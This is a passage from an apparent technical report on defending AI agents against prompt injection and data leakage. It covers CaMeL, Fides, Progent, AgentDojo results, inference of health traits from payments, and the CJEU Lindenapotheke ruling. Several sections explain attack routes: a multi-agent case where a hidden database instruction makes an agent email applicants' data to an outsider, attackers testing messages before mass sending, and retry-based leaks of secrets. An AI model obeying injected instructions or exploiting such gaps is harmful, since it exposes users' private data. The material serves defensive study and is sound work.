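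Some recent tests found no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports none against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts on Claude Code's auto mode in 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models. These are strong results, but a sample can't establish a rate of zero. If the true rate were 0.4% and the attempts were independent, all 720 would still fail about one time in 18. Repeated attempts in the same scenario are probably not independent, which makes the evidence weaker.

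Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for coding agents, but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could catch an instruction that looks like a normal step in setting up a project but installs a malicious program. He also thinks that blocking 99% of attacks is not enough, because attackers look for the remaining 1%.

A success rate of 0.2% is a real obstacle for an attacker who sends one message to one person, but a much smaller one for an attacker who writes to 100,000 customers whose agents all run the same model. About 200 of those agents would follow the instruction. The attacker can also open an account with the same agent, test messages on it and send only one that works, which could make the number far higher.

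## Following data after it has been read: CaMeL

An API server cannot control what happens to a record after sending it, so GitHub could not keep a private salary out of a public pull request.

Information-flow control addresses this gap. Software labels data when a program reads them and keeps the label attached wherever the data go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) describes such labels as specifying the security properties of data throughout their life in a system. An enforcement point can then check both the label on what an agent is about to send and the agent's right to send it.

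### Labels that travel with the data

A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data can be trusted, or who could have written it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rules for combining labels. When a program makes new text from two sources, only people who may read both may read the result, so the program takes the intersection of the two reader lists. Anyone who could have written either source may have influenced the result, so the program takes the union of the two writer lists.

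Suppose the trading agent writes a note using a brokerage statement, which the customer and her accountant may read, and a hospital bill, which she and the hospital may read.

readers: {customer, accountant} ∩ {customer, hospital} = {customer}

writers: {brokerage} ∪ {hospital} = {brokerage, hospital}

The agent may show her the note but may not send it to the accountant or the hospital. If the note also draws on a stranger's email, the stranger counts as one of its writers and the whole note becomes untrusted.

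Labels only get stricter under these rules, so a system that never relaxed them would soon block ordinary work. The accountant needs the customer's total medical expenses for her tax return, but that total comes from bills the accountant may not read. A rule could let the total go to the accountant while the bills stay private. Permitting the release of restricted data in this way is called declassification. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish declassification from endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. An endorsement rule might let the amount on an emailed invoice set the amount of a payment.

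### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") applies these ideas to AI agents. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

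1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program in a restricted version of Python. It never reads the emails, files or web pages that the plan will use.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
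4. The interpreter stores each value with tags for the sources it came from and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

CaMeL calls the tags "capabilities", but they differ from Hardy's, which give their holder the right to use a file. A capability in CaMeL describes a value and restricts what the agent may do with it.

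An attacker's message can reach the quarantined model, but that model's response becomes the value of a variable. The planning model has already written the plan and doesn't see the message, so the message can't change the plan even if the quarantined model follows every injected instruction. The success rates in the previous section, by contrast, depend on how well a model resists such instructions. In the Supabase demonstration, a plan for listing the latest tickets would have had no step that read the private tokens.

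### One plan and two emails

Suppose the customer keeps a tax spreadsheet that she shares with her accountant. She tells her agent, "Email my tax spreadsheet to my accountant. Her address is in her last message." The planning model writes this plan:

```
sheet   = open_file("tax spreadsheet")
mail    = search_inbox("accountant")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", mail)
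send_email(address, sheet)
```

The interpreter opens the spreadsheet and takes its permitted readers from the file's sharing list, which names the customer and the accountant. The policy for `send_email` requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the contents.

| Address the quarantined model returns | Permitted readers of the spreadsheet | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's | customer, accountant | send |
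| A stranger's | customer, accountant | refuse |

The second row could result from a stranger's email that turned up in the search and misled the quarantined model. The plan ran as written, so protecting the plan would not have been enough. The interpreter stopped the outgoing email because the stranger wasn't on the list.

The policy will also block some emails that the customer wants to send. If she asks the agent to include her hospital bill, she is the only permitted reader of the combined contents, so the email can't be sent even to the right address. She would need a declassification rule, or she would have to send the bill herself. A stricter policy could also require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. That would block the email in the first row too, because its address came from an inbox that anyone can write to.

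### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have mostly tested such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, and its security tests combine these with an attacker's injected instructions. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, count 949 such tests. Their comparison of defences using OpenAI's GPT-4o includes CaMeL's published results, which they could not fully reproduce.

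| Defence | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| A model that filters tool results | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there was no attack, the agent solved about 29 fewer tasks per 100 with CaMeL than without it. The solve rate with CaMeL is uncertain by almost ten percentage points either way. Under attack, the agent solved slightly more tasks with CaMeL than without it, because the injected instructions also diverted the unprotected agent from the user's task.

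CaMeL also costs more to run. Model providers charge by the token, which here means a short piece of text, not an access token. For the median task, Debenedetti and colleagues report 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without CaMeL.

The CaMeL results in the table were obtained with a model released in 2024 and come from an early version of the paper, which later appeared at a conference in 2026. A stronger model should write better plans. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and found that the loss in solved tasks tended to be smaller for more capable models.

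The share of tasks CaMeL solves also depends on how much of it is switched on. Without policies, CaMeL still protects the plan but lets the agent send any data to any address the plan produces. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL solved.

The last row of the table makes the 0% less impressive. Bhagwatkar and colleagues got the same result by using a second language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool results, although this model isn't guaranteed to detect new attacks. They conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak to separate good defences from poor ones. The argument for CaMeL therefore rests mainly on its design, which limits what an attack can do even when the attack manipulates a model's output.

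### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the protection of the plan "control-flow integrity". The tools the agent calls, and the order in which it calls them, must stay within a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the plan runs, but they can't add a branch. If the plan says to alert the customer when a bill exceeds 500 dollars, a false bill can trigger the alert but not a payment, because the plan doesn't include one.

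This doesn't make the data correct. Costa and colleagues describe an email that leads a quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The customer might then believe she has no bills, even though the agent made only permitted calls.

CaMeL also would not have kept the diabetes diagnosis from the trading agent in the second section, since the customer was entitled to the email and had given the agent her inbox. The quarantined model might still read the diagnosis while looking for bills, but the labels would then keep the agent from emailing it to anyone except the customer and the hospital.

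Like an API server, CaMeL enforces its policies even when they are mistaken. If the customer's spreadsheet is still shared with an accountant she dismissed last year, the policy lets the agent email it to him. Labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, and acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely.

A CaMeL policy checks one tool call at a time, just before the interpreter makes it, so it can't easily express a requirement about the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's rule that an agent must resolve or escalate an incident ticket before it finishes. An agent breaks this rule by failing to make a call, so there is no call for a policy to block. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and checks the diagram against such rules before any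 tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as a counterexample and tries to repair the plan. The diagram simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

People have to do most of the remaining work, including writing policies for each tool and deciding which sources to trust. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the burden of implementing CaMeL heavy. When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the task fails unless someone grants an exception. The system can ask the user each time, but Claude Code users nearly always accept approval prompts. Kolluri's team tries to reduce the number of prompts with Prudentia, a planner that uses the labels and policies to choose steps that are less likely to be blocked.

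### Information that leaves without being sent

Suppose a plan emails a business partner only if the customer's balance exceeds 100,000 dollars. Even if the email says only "Hello", the partner can learn something about the balance from its arrival. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. CaMeL catches this simple form because its interpreter treats any call inside the condition as depending on the balance.

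Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking misses a less direct kind of leak. If a secret determines which step a program skips, a monitor that follows only the steps that run doesn't label the values the skipped step would have changed. Those values can then depend on the secret and still be labeled public.

Another gap is in the code that retries a failed plan, which lies outside the part of CaMeL that tracks data. Whether a policy blocks an attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal a yes-or-no answer about that secret, and repeated attempts can reveal many. Twenty such answers can distinguish 2^20 = 1,048,576 values, enough to identify any whole-dollar balance below $1 million.

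CaMeL has no proof that rules such leaks out, and the CaMeL paper calls a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and gave a computer-checked proof that in every LLMbda program, secret inputs don't affect what an outsider can observe, apart from what the outsider learns from whether the program finishes. An agent written in LLMbda solved about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off. Two of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded, so the proof evidently doesn't cover everything the benchmark counts as an attack.

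### When one agent instructs another

A company that gives each of its agents its own copy of CaMeL may still be open to attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents: one that coordinated the work, one that queried a database of job applicants, and one that sent notifications. The researchers hid an instruction in the database, and a user then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants.

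The plans of the coordinator and the database agent didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, and the hidden instruction went with it. The notification agent treats whatever the coordinator writes as a trusted request from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The test shows that the plan wasn't protected, but the researchers ran it without data policies, so it doesn't show whether a policy would have stopped the email.

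Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is small, but it closes a route that an attacker who knows the design could choose deliberately.

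All the agents have to take part. If the hospital's billing assistant writes to the customer in ordinary email, any labels it had attached to her diagnosis are lost before the trading agent opens the message. The trading agent's software then has to guess the labels from the sender and recipients.

### Fides

Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also tracks who may read each piece of data and whether that data is trustworthy. CaMeL's planning model writes a program in advance, whereas the model in Fides chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent. It may read results that are safe for it to see. If a result would make the model's context less trusted, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

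Before a consequential action, the software can require that the decision to act came from trusted data. It can also require, before sending anything out, that every recipient is allowed to read the contents. With only the second check, an attacker could still trigger an email, but only to people allowed to read it.

Sometimes the model has to know what a hidden variable contains. Suppose the customer asks the agent to look through her email and set up a meeting if someone has requested one. Fides can ask a quarantined model whether anyone has, and restrict its answer to "yes" or "no". A policy can allow the agent to act on this answer, because one bit is too small to contain an injected instruction.

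Zhou and Zhang point out that an important decision can still depend on a short answer. If an agent asks whether a draft is approved for release outside the company, a "yes" can lead it to send out confidential data. The agent must therefore check whether the source has the right to approve the release, even if the source can only give a short answer.

Costa and colleagues also tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the shares of tasks solved without an attack:

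| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, Fides solved 50% of tasks. The ordinary agent solved 42% with the same checks and 84% without them. Hiding untrusted results therefore recovers some of the tasks lost to the checks, though not in travel, where the checks block little and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides solved 68% of the travel tasks.

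A better model can't recover every task. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment. Fides blocks these on purpose, because an attacker could also put instructions in the file. Of the banking tasks, 44% require the agent to choose its actions based on data it finds along the way, compared with 5% of the office tasks. So a company would get much more use from Fides in some departments than in others.

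With the checks on, no attack succeeded, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against Fides, but Costa and colleagues ruled them out after inspecting them by hand. Across the test, they did not count an attack as successful if a check had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack only altered some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies they had chosen.

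Fides tracks direct copies of data but not implicit flows, because blocking those as well would rule out most useful work. It also does not cover side channels such as request timing and network packet size.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a set of permissions, as AC4A does, and does not track data flow. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

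A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the task proceeds. An attacker could manipulate the model into proposing broader permissions, so a separate program, a logic solver, compares the old rules with the new. If the new rules allow only calls that the old ones already allowed, they take effect at once. For example, a change from "Slack messages to anyone" to "Slack messages to Alice" takes effect without approval. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval.

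On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without a notable loss in solved tasks, even with every expansion approved automatically. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion. That reviewer was looking for inappropriate rules, and an ordinary user in a hurry may do worse.

Progent doesn't track where the contents of a message came from. If the rules allow any Slack message to Alice, the agent can send her either a summary of the customer's trades or the customer's diagnosis. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent can't stop attacks that use only calls the task needs, or attacks that alter only the agent's text.

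| | What it tracks | Successful attacks without and with it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | sources and readers of each value | 57.7%, 0% | some implicit flows |
| Fides | trust and readers of each value and of the model's context | 152 attacks, none | all implicit flows |
| Progent | tool names and arguments | 39.9%, 1.0% | origin of the data in a permitted call |

All the figures come from AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but the research teams ran different attacks and counted successes differently, so the table can't be used to rank the three systems. Progent is the easiest to add to an existing agent because it sits between the agent and its tools and needs no labels. CaMeL and Fides require changes to the agent itself, but they can distinguish a permitted email from a forbidden one to the same address.

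### A narrow policy and a broad token

Even a correct policy can lose its limits before it reaches the server that carries out the action. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system correctly records both the summary and the recipient. But when it issues a token for the mail service, it reduces the permission to "send mail". The mail service accepts the token as valid and would deliver any document to anyone.

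At PocketOS, nobody had written down a narrower permission than the one Railway's token carried. Here the user's decision is on record, and the system drops two parts of it in translation. Zhou and Zhang therefore treat recording the user's intention and enforcing the record as separate duties. They state the condition for the second duty as follows:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

*P* is the policy the user approved, *M(P)* is the tokens and checks that implement it, and *ℰ* is the set of events they would allow. The function *α* translates those events into the policy's own terms, such as "this document to this person", and *⟦P⟧* is the set of events the policy permits. In words, the controls must allow only what the policy permits.

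If the user has 200 documents and 50 contacts, the token allows 200 × 50 = 10,000 combinations of one document and one recipient. The policy permits one of them, so the other 9,999 violate the condition, even if the agent never uses them. The condition restricts only what the controls allow, so controls that also blocked the summary to Alice would satisfy it, though they would be useless.

The system can fix the fault by having the mail service check the recipient and the document, or by checking them before the request reaches the service. CaMeL's interpreter does the second. As with AC4A, this works only if the agent can't obtain the token and bypass the interpreter.

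Software can check the condition automatically if the policy and the possible effects are written in a simple enough logical language, and if no action can bypass the controls. The translation *α* must also include every effect a call could have, which is hard to ensure when another company runs the tool. For example, a language translation service might start sending its inputs to a subcontractor without changing its name or arguments, and a check based on the old description would still pass. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that list what each operation may read, send and change. Someone has to update these contracts whenever the tool changes.

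### Two agents and one purchase

A user's limit can also be exceeded when an agent delegates work. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the user ends up with two items.

Each token looks correct on its own, but together the tokens allow two purchases, and the policy permits at most one. An auditor therefore has to apply that limit to the whole history of the task.

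The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves the one permitted purchase before buying, leaving nothing for the other agent to reserve. The check and the reservation have to happen as a single step. Otherwise, both agents could see that one purchase remained and reserve it.

Retries can cause the same error with only one agent. If the shop's reply doesn't arrive, the agent can't tell whether the order went through. Conventional software repeats the request with the same identifier, so the shop can recognise a duplicate. A language model may instead change its plan after the failure and order from another shop, which has no record of the identifier. Zhou and Zhang would keep the purchase reserved until someone finds out what happened to the original order. This prevents a second purchase, but the user may end up with nothing if the shop never answers.

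## What an AI system can know without reading the record

The trading agent can't open a customer's medical file, but it may be able to see whom she pays. If her transaction history includes card payments, the agent can infer things about her health from data she has let it read. The fourth condition, that the agent can't learn restricted data without reading them, can therefore fail while the other three hold.

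### From a payment to a diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A brokerage has 100,000 customers, of whom 500 (0.5%) have kidney failure. Every month, 60% of those 500 pay a dialysis clinic, and so do 0.05% of the other 99,500, perhaps for a parent's treatment.

patients who pay a clinic: 500 × 0.6 = 300

other customers who pay a clinic: 99,500 × 0.0005 ≈ 50

probability of kidney failure, given the payments: 300 / (300 + 50) ≈ 86%

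Without seeing the payments, the agent's best estimate of the probability that any given customer is a patient is 0.5%. A single payment pattern raises that to 86% for the customers who show it. The agent would still be wrong about one in seven of the customers it picked out, and it would miss the 200 patients who don't pay a clinic themselves.

The clinic payment is a strong clue because it is 1,200 times as common among patients as among everyone else. Most clues are much weaker. If 90% of patients and 30% of other customers pay a pharmacy each month, a pharmacy payment raises the probability of kidney failure only from 0.5% to about 1.5%. Combining clues raises it further. If the two payments are independent within each group, a customer who makes both has kidney failure with a probability of about 95%. The true figure is probably lower, because someone who pays for a parent's dialysis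 may well buy the parent's medicine too.

Payment data also often can't show who in a household is ill. The survey behind *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) asked 4,248 American consumers whether they, someone in their household or someone who shared their Amazon account had diabetes, and 516 said yes. A model that predicted those answers perfectly still couldn't identify the person with diabetes.

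The labels that CaMeL and Fides attach to data don't close this gap. A conclusion the agent draws from payments gets the payments' labels. If the customer's accountant is allowed to read her payments, the agent is also allowed to tell the accountant that she probably has kidney failure, even though the hospital would never show the accountant her record.

### Picking out a person

The trading agent already has the account holder's identity, so it only has to infer the illness. A company that buys payment data without names can see that somebody pays a dialysis clinic, but it still has to work out who.

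Removing names from data protects people less than one might expect. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data contained no names or account numbers, only the shop, the day and the price of each purchase. In their example, an acquaintance knows that Scott went to a bakery on 23 September and to a restaurant on 24 September. If only one person in the data made both visits, that person is Scott, and the acquaintance can look up everything else he bought.

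Four such purchases, chosen at random, were enough to single out 90% of the people. Knowing the approximate prices as well raised the risk of identification by 22% on average. The study measured how many people were unique in the data, not how many a stranger could name. To name Scott, a stranger would still have to know four of his purchases from somewhere else, such as his posts or a receipt.

Language models make it easier to find such outside information. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent access to the internet and the pseudonymous profiles of users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The agent identified users with high precision, doing work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

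One kind of inference can lead to the other. Once the acquaintance has found Scott's payments, she or he can infer his illness from a monthly charge from a dialysis clinic. Protecting Scott's identity would have prevented this, but the same protection wouldn't help the brokerage customer, because she can't be anonymous to an agent that manages her money.

### What language models can infer

In 2023, the evidence that language models could infer personal traits came mainly from forum posts. Staab, Vero and colleagues (*Beyond Memorization*, 2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine models, including GPT-4, to infer eight attributes of each writer, such as age, income and location. GPT-4 inferred that one person came from Melbourne from their complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there.

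The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time. It cost a hundredth of what human labellers would and took 1/240 of the time. The researchers had worked out the correct answers by reading the profiles, sometimes with a search engine. The 85% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, and the models could not get credit for a trait those readers had missed. The eight attributes also did not include any illness.

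Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steered a conversation towards harmless-looking questions whose answers revealed personal information about the user. An agent that talks to its customer can likewise learn things beyond the data she has connected, for example by asking whether she needs to keep certain mornings free.

Tools that strip names and places from text don't prevent this kind of inference, and would have left the hook turn in place. *Beyond PII* (2025) found them not very effective when the clue is implicit, as when a landmark reveals the city.

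Newer studies use data that people didn't create to describe themselves. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini guessed people's age groups using only the advertisements they had been shown online. It was right for 41% of them, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common group, and its average error was less than one group. These guesses are poor evidence about any one person, but good enough for a company sorting a million people.

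Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026), in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, describe a system that already uses a language model to profile tens of millions of customers of a major Japanese bank for advertising. The system works in three stages, without the model reading each customer's payments.

1. It rewrites each item on the payment records in general terms, after a web search if the name is unclear.
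2. Software finds combinations that many customers share, such as baby formula, nappies and a cot within a short period. For each combination, the model writes down what it suggests about the buyer ("recently had a child") and estimates how many such buyers the description fits.
3. The software groups similar descriptions under tags, so that staff can search for customers by tag.

The estimate in the second stage has the same role as the 86% in the dialysis example, although Mitsuhashi and colleagues don't claim it is an accurate probability. On a public dataset of Amazon purchases, the tags predicted people's survey answers about as well as a model that read each person's whole history.

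Asking the model about combinations instead of customers reduced the number of cases almost a thousandfold. Mitsuhashi and colleagues estimate that even the slower method would cost only 0.1 to 1 cent per customer, or $10,000 to $100,000 for the whole bank.

The people who built the system deliberately left out sexual orientation. Customers' protection depends on that decision, because the payments are unchanged and another system could infer their sexual orientation from them.

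### Illnesses that show in a reply

An agent with permission to know about a user's illness can reveal it without mentioning it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with assistants that handle routine messages for a user. In one example, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The colleague arranging the trip can guess that the user has diabetes, even though the reply never mentions it.

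Huang and colleagues built 950 test cases from 10 invented users, 10 sensitive traits and 10 tasks such as booking a flight or a dinner. In each case, the assistant's memory held 27 ordinary facts about the user and three records that pointed to one sensitive trait, which the assistant didn't need for the task. A second model read the incoming message and the reply, and guessed the trait. To allow for lucky guesses, they repeated the test without the three records and subtracted the result.

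| Model | Trait named, privacy prompt | Trait guessed, ordinary prompt | Trait guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

The privacy prompt told the assistant to be careful with sensitive information. It reduced guessing for every model, and no model's rate of completed tasks fell by more than 2.3 percentage points. But a company that searched the replies for forbidden words would conclude that GPT-6.1-Sol never leaked, even though the reader guessed the trait in a quarter of cases.

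The test makes leaks more likely by allowing the reader three guesses and counting a case as a leak if any one of five sampled replies reveals the trait. A single email would reveal the trait less often. The users are also synthetic, and a busy hotel clerk may not be trying to guess anything.

This changes the shared inbox example in the second section. Even if the hospital stopped its billing assistant from naming a diagnosis in emails, the trading agent might still infer diabetes from a charge for "glucose monitor training". Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the hotel room has a refrigerator without saying what it is for. Such details are harder to leave out of a bill, because the customer has a right to know what she is paying for.

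### Pharmacy orders as health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. European courts have had to decide whether health data includes information from which someone could infer an illness.

The case began when one German pharmacist sued another under competition law. The defendant, who owned a pharmacy called Lindenapotheke, had sold medicines on Amazon since 2017. The plaintiff wanted the sales stopped until customers could consent to the use of their health data. The medicines were pharmacy-only but needed no prescription, so a buyer might have wanted them for someone else.

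The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *ND v DR* on 4 October 2024 that the orders were health data. An order links a medicine to a name and an address, and the Court held that data counts as health data if someone can learn about a person's health from it by "collation or deduction". This applies even if the conclusion is wrong, the seller didn't want to draw it, or the medicine was for a relative of the buyer. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* notes that the Court went against the advice of its Advocate General.

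The ruling doesn't ban such sales. According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the seller has to tell customers clearly what will happen to their data and get their explicit consent.

The Court's reasoning seems to cover a monthly payment to a dialysis clinic, although the case concerned orders for specific medicines and a card payment identifies only the merchant. The clinic payment reveals more about the payer's health than an order for hay fever tablets does. The same reasoning would also protect the 50 customers in the example who pay a clinic but don't have kidney failure.

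It is less clear how far this would extend, because almost any bank statement supports some guess about health. If all payments counted as health data, banks would need explicit consent for everything they do with them. Customers might approve those requests routinely, as Claude Code's users do with nearly all of their permission prompts.

The judgment gives a European customer a basis for a complaint or a lawsuit, but it doesn't make any server refuse a request. A scope such as "read transactions" covers payments to a clinic as well as to a coffee shop until someone divides it into narrower scopes.

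### Showing the agent less

The brokerage could replace merchants' names with categories, and broader categories would hide more. These figures are again invented, apart from the arithmetic in the last column.

| What the agent sees each month | Patients with such a payment | Others with such a payment | Probability of kidney failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dialysis clinic" | 60% | 0.05% | 86% |
| "Health care" | 90% | 20% | 2.2% |
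| "Services" | 99% | 95% | 0.5% |

Labeling a transaction "Health care" removes most of the clue and still lets the agent add up the customer's medical expenses for a tax return. The label "Services" removes nearly all of it but makes that sum impossible. A trading agent that only has to keep enough cash ready needs dates and amounts, so broad categories barely hinder it. They hinder it more if the customer also wants it to find a forgotten subscription or a duplicate charge.

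Dates and amounts alone can reveal the clinic. Three equal charges a week for a year, all labelled "services", would make anyone who knows how dialysis works suspect a dialysis clinic. De Montjoye and colleagues found a similar weakness in purchase data they had blurred to protect identities. They grouped 350 shops together, widened each date to 15 days and gave only rough prices. Four known purchases then singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%.

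The server could instead withhold the list of payments and answer a question, such as how much will leave the account by Friday. The agent learns that the total is 1,850 dollars, but not who receives it. If it also asks about Thursday and gets 1,450 dollars, it can subtract to find a bill of 400 dollars, as in the payroll example in the first section, but it still doesn't know whose bill it is. This is less flexible for the customer, because somebody has to build each question into the server in advance. The agent can't tell her why Friday's total is so high, for example.

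Differential privacy mathematically limits what such answers reveal. A procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The usual method adds random noise to the answer. The average size of the noise is the most that one person's data could change the answer, divided by ε.

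Differential privacy works well for statistics about many people. If the brokerage publishes how many customers pay dialysis clinics, one customer changes the count by at most 1. With ε = 1, the added noise shifts the count by about 1 on average, which hardly matters in a count of 350.

Adding noise works badly for an agent that serves one customer. To hide any single bill of up to 400 dollars in her monthly total, the server would have to add noise averaging 400 dollars at the same ε. An agent that used the noisy total to decide how much cash to keep ready would often miss a payment or leave money idle.

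Differential privacy does not stop the inference about kidney failure either. The brokerage could release the 60% and the 0.05% with hardly any noise, since both describe large groups. The agent could then apply them to the payments the customer has let it see. Differential privacy limits what others can learn because her data is in the statistics, but the agent would reach the same conclusion if her data had never been included.

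### Records in a model's weights

An agent can also know a record's contents from training. Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes an existing model, or trains it further, on all its files and then lets staff and outside agents ask it questions. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. When somebody asks about a patient, the model may answer from its weights without sending a request to the records server.

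Nobody can put a permission check on one fact inside the weights, because training spreads its effects over many numbers that also serve other purposes. The hospital can control who uses the model, but everyone allowed to use it has potential access to everything in it. Removing a patient's file from the server after training doesn't change the model, just as making a repository private didn't change Bing's copy.

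Models sometimes repeat their training data word for word. Staab and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that larger models do this more, and that models are more likely to repeat text that appears more often in the training data. In a Microsoft paper, *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn that fine-tuning on internal data can leak confidential material to employees who have no right to it.

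The simplest remedy is to train only on data that every user may see, so that the weights contain no restricted information to leak. How much data this excludes depends on how the organisation divides its files. If ten departments each have 1,000 private documents and share another 500, training can use less than 5% of the total.

Training a separate model for each level of access avoids that loss in principle, but it leaves each model with little training data. *DOMBA* (2024) tested this approach and found that it can make the models substantially less useful.

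Differentially private training limits how much any single record can affect the weights. It protects a patient whose details appear in one file much better than a planned merger that 200 documents discuss. The ε values add up across a group of records, so if ε = 0.1 for each document, the limit for all 200 is *e*^20, a factor of about 485 million, which is effectively no limit.

### A separate component for each set of records

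In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) reject differential privacy as a way to control access because it only makes a leak less likely, and they hold that access control is all or nothing. They propose storing what a model learns from different data in separate parts of the model.

They start from a general model and leave its weights fixed. They then group the organisation's records into "domains", each of which contains records that require the same credentials. For each domain they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on or off. A user logs in, the surrounding system looks up which domains she may read, and only the adapters for those domains help to produce her answer. In their notation, a user *u* with access to the set of domains *S<sub>u</sub>* gets answers computed with

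*W<sub>S<sub>u</sub></sub>* = the union of *W<sub>s</sub>* for every domain *s* in *S<sub>u</sub>*

where *W<sub>s</sub>* is the set of weights that domain *s* changed in training. The general model's fixed weights take part as well.

A hospital billing clerk would use the model with the billing adapter on and the cardiology adapter off. She could not extract a cardiology note however she phrased her question, because the weights that the note affected would not be used to compute the answer. This guarantee depends on the login system and on the general model never having been trained on the records. The design in effect moves the permission check back into ordinary software.

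Many people are allowed to read more than one domain, and Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways of serving them. "Activate" switches on all relevant adapters at once, "Merge" combines them into one beforehand, and "Union" trains a new adapter on the combined data. They tested these methods on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five public datasets in place of company records.

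In one test, an auditor asks questions from a domain, first as a user with access to that domain and then as a user without it, and compares the accuracy of the answers. This gap was measured for Llama users with access to two domains on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions split into ten topics.

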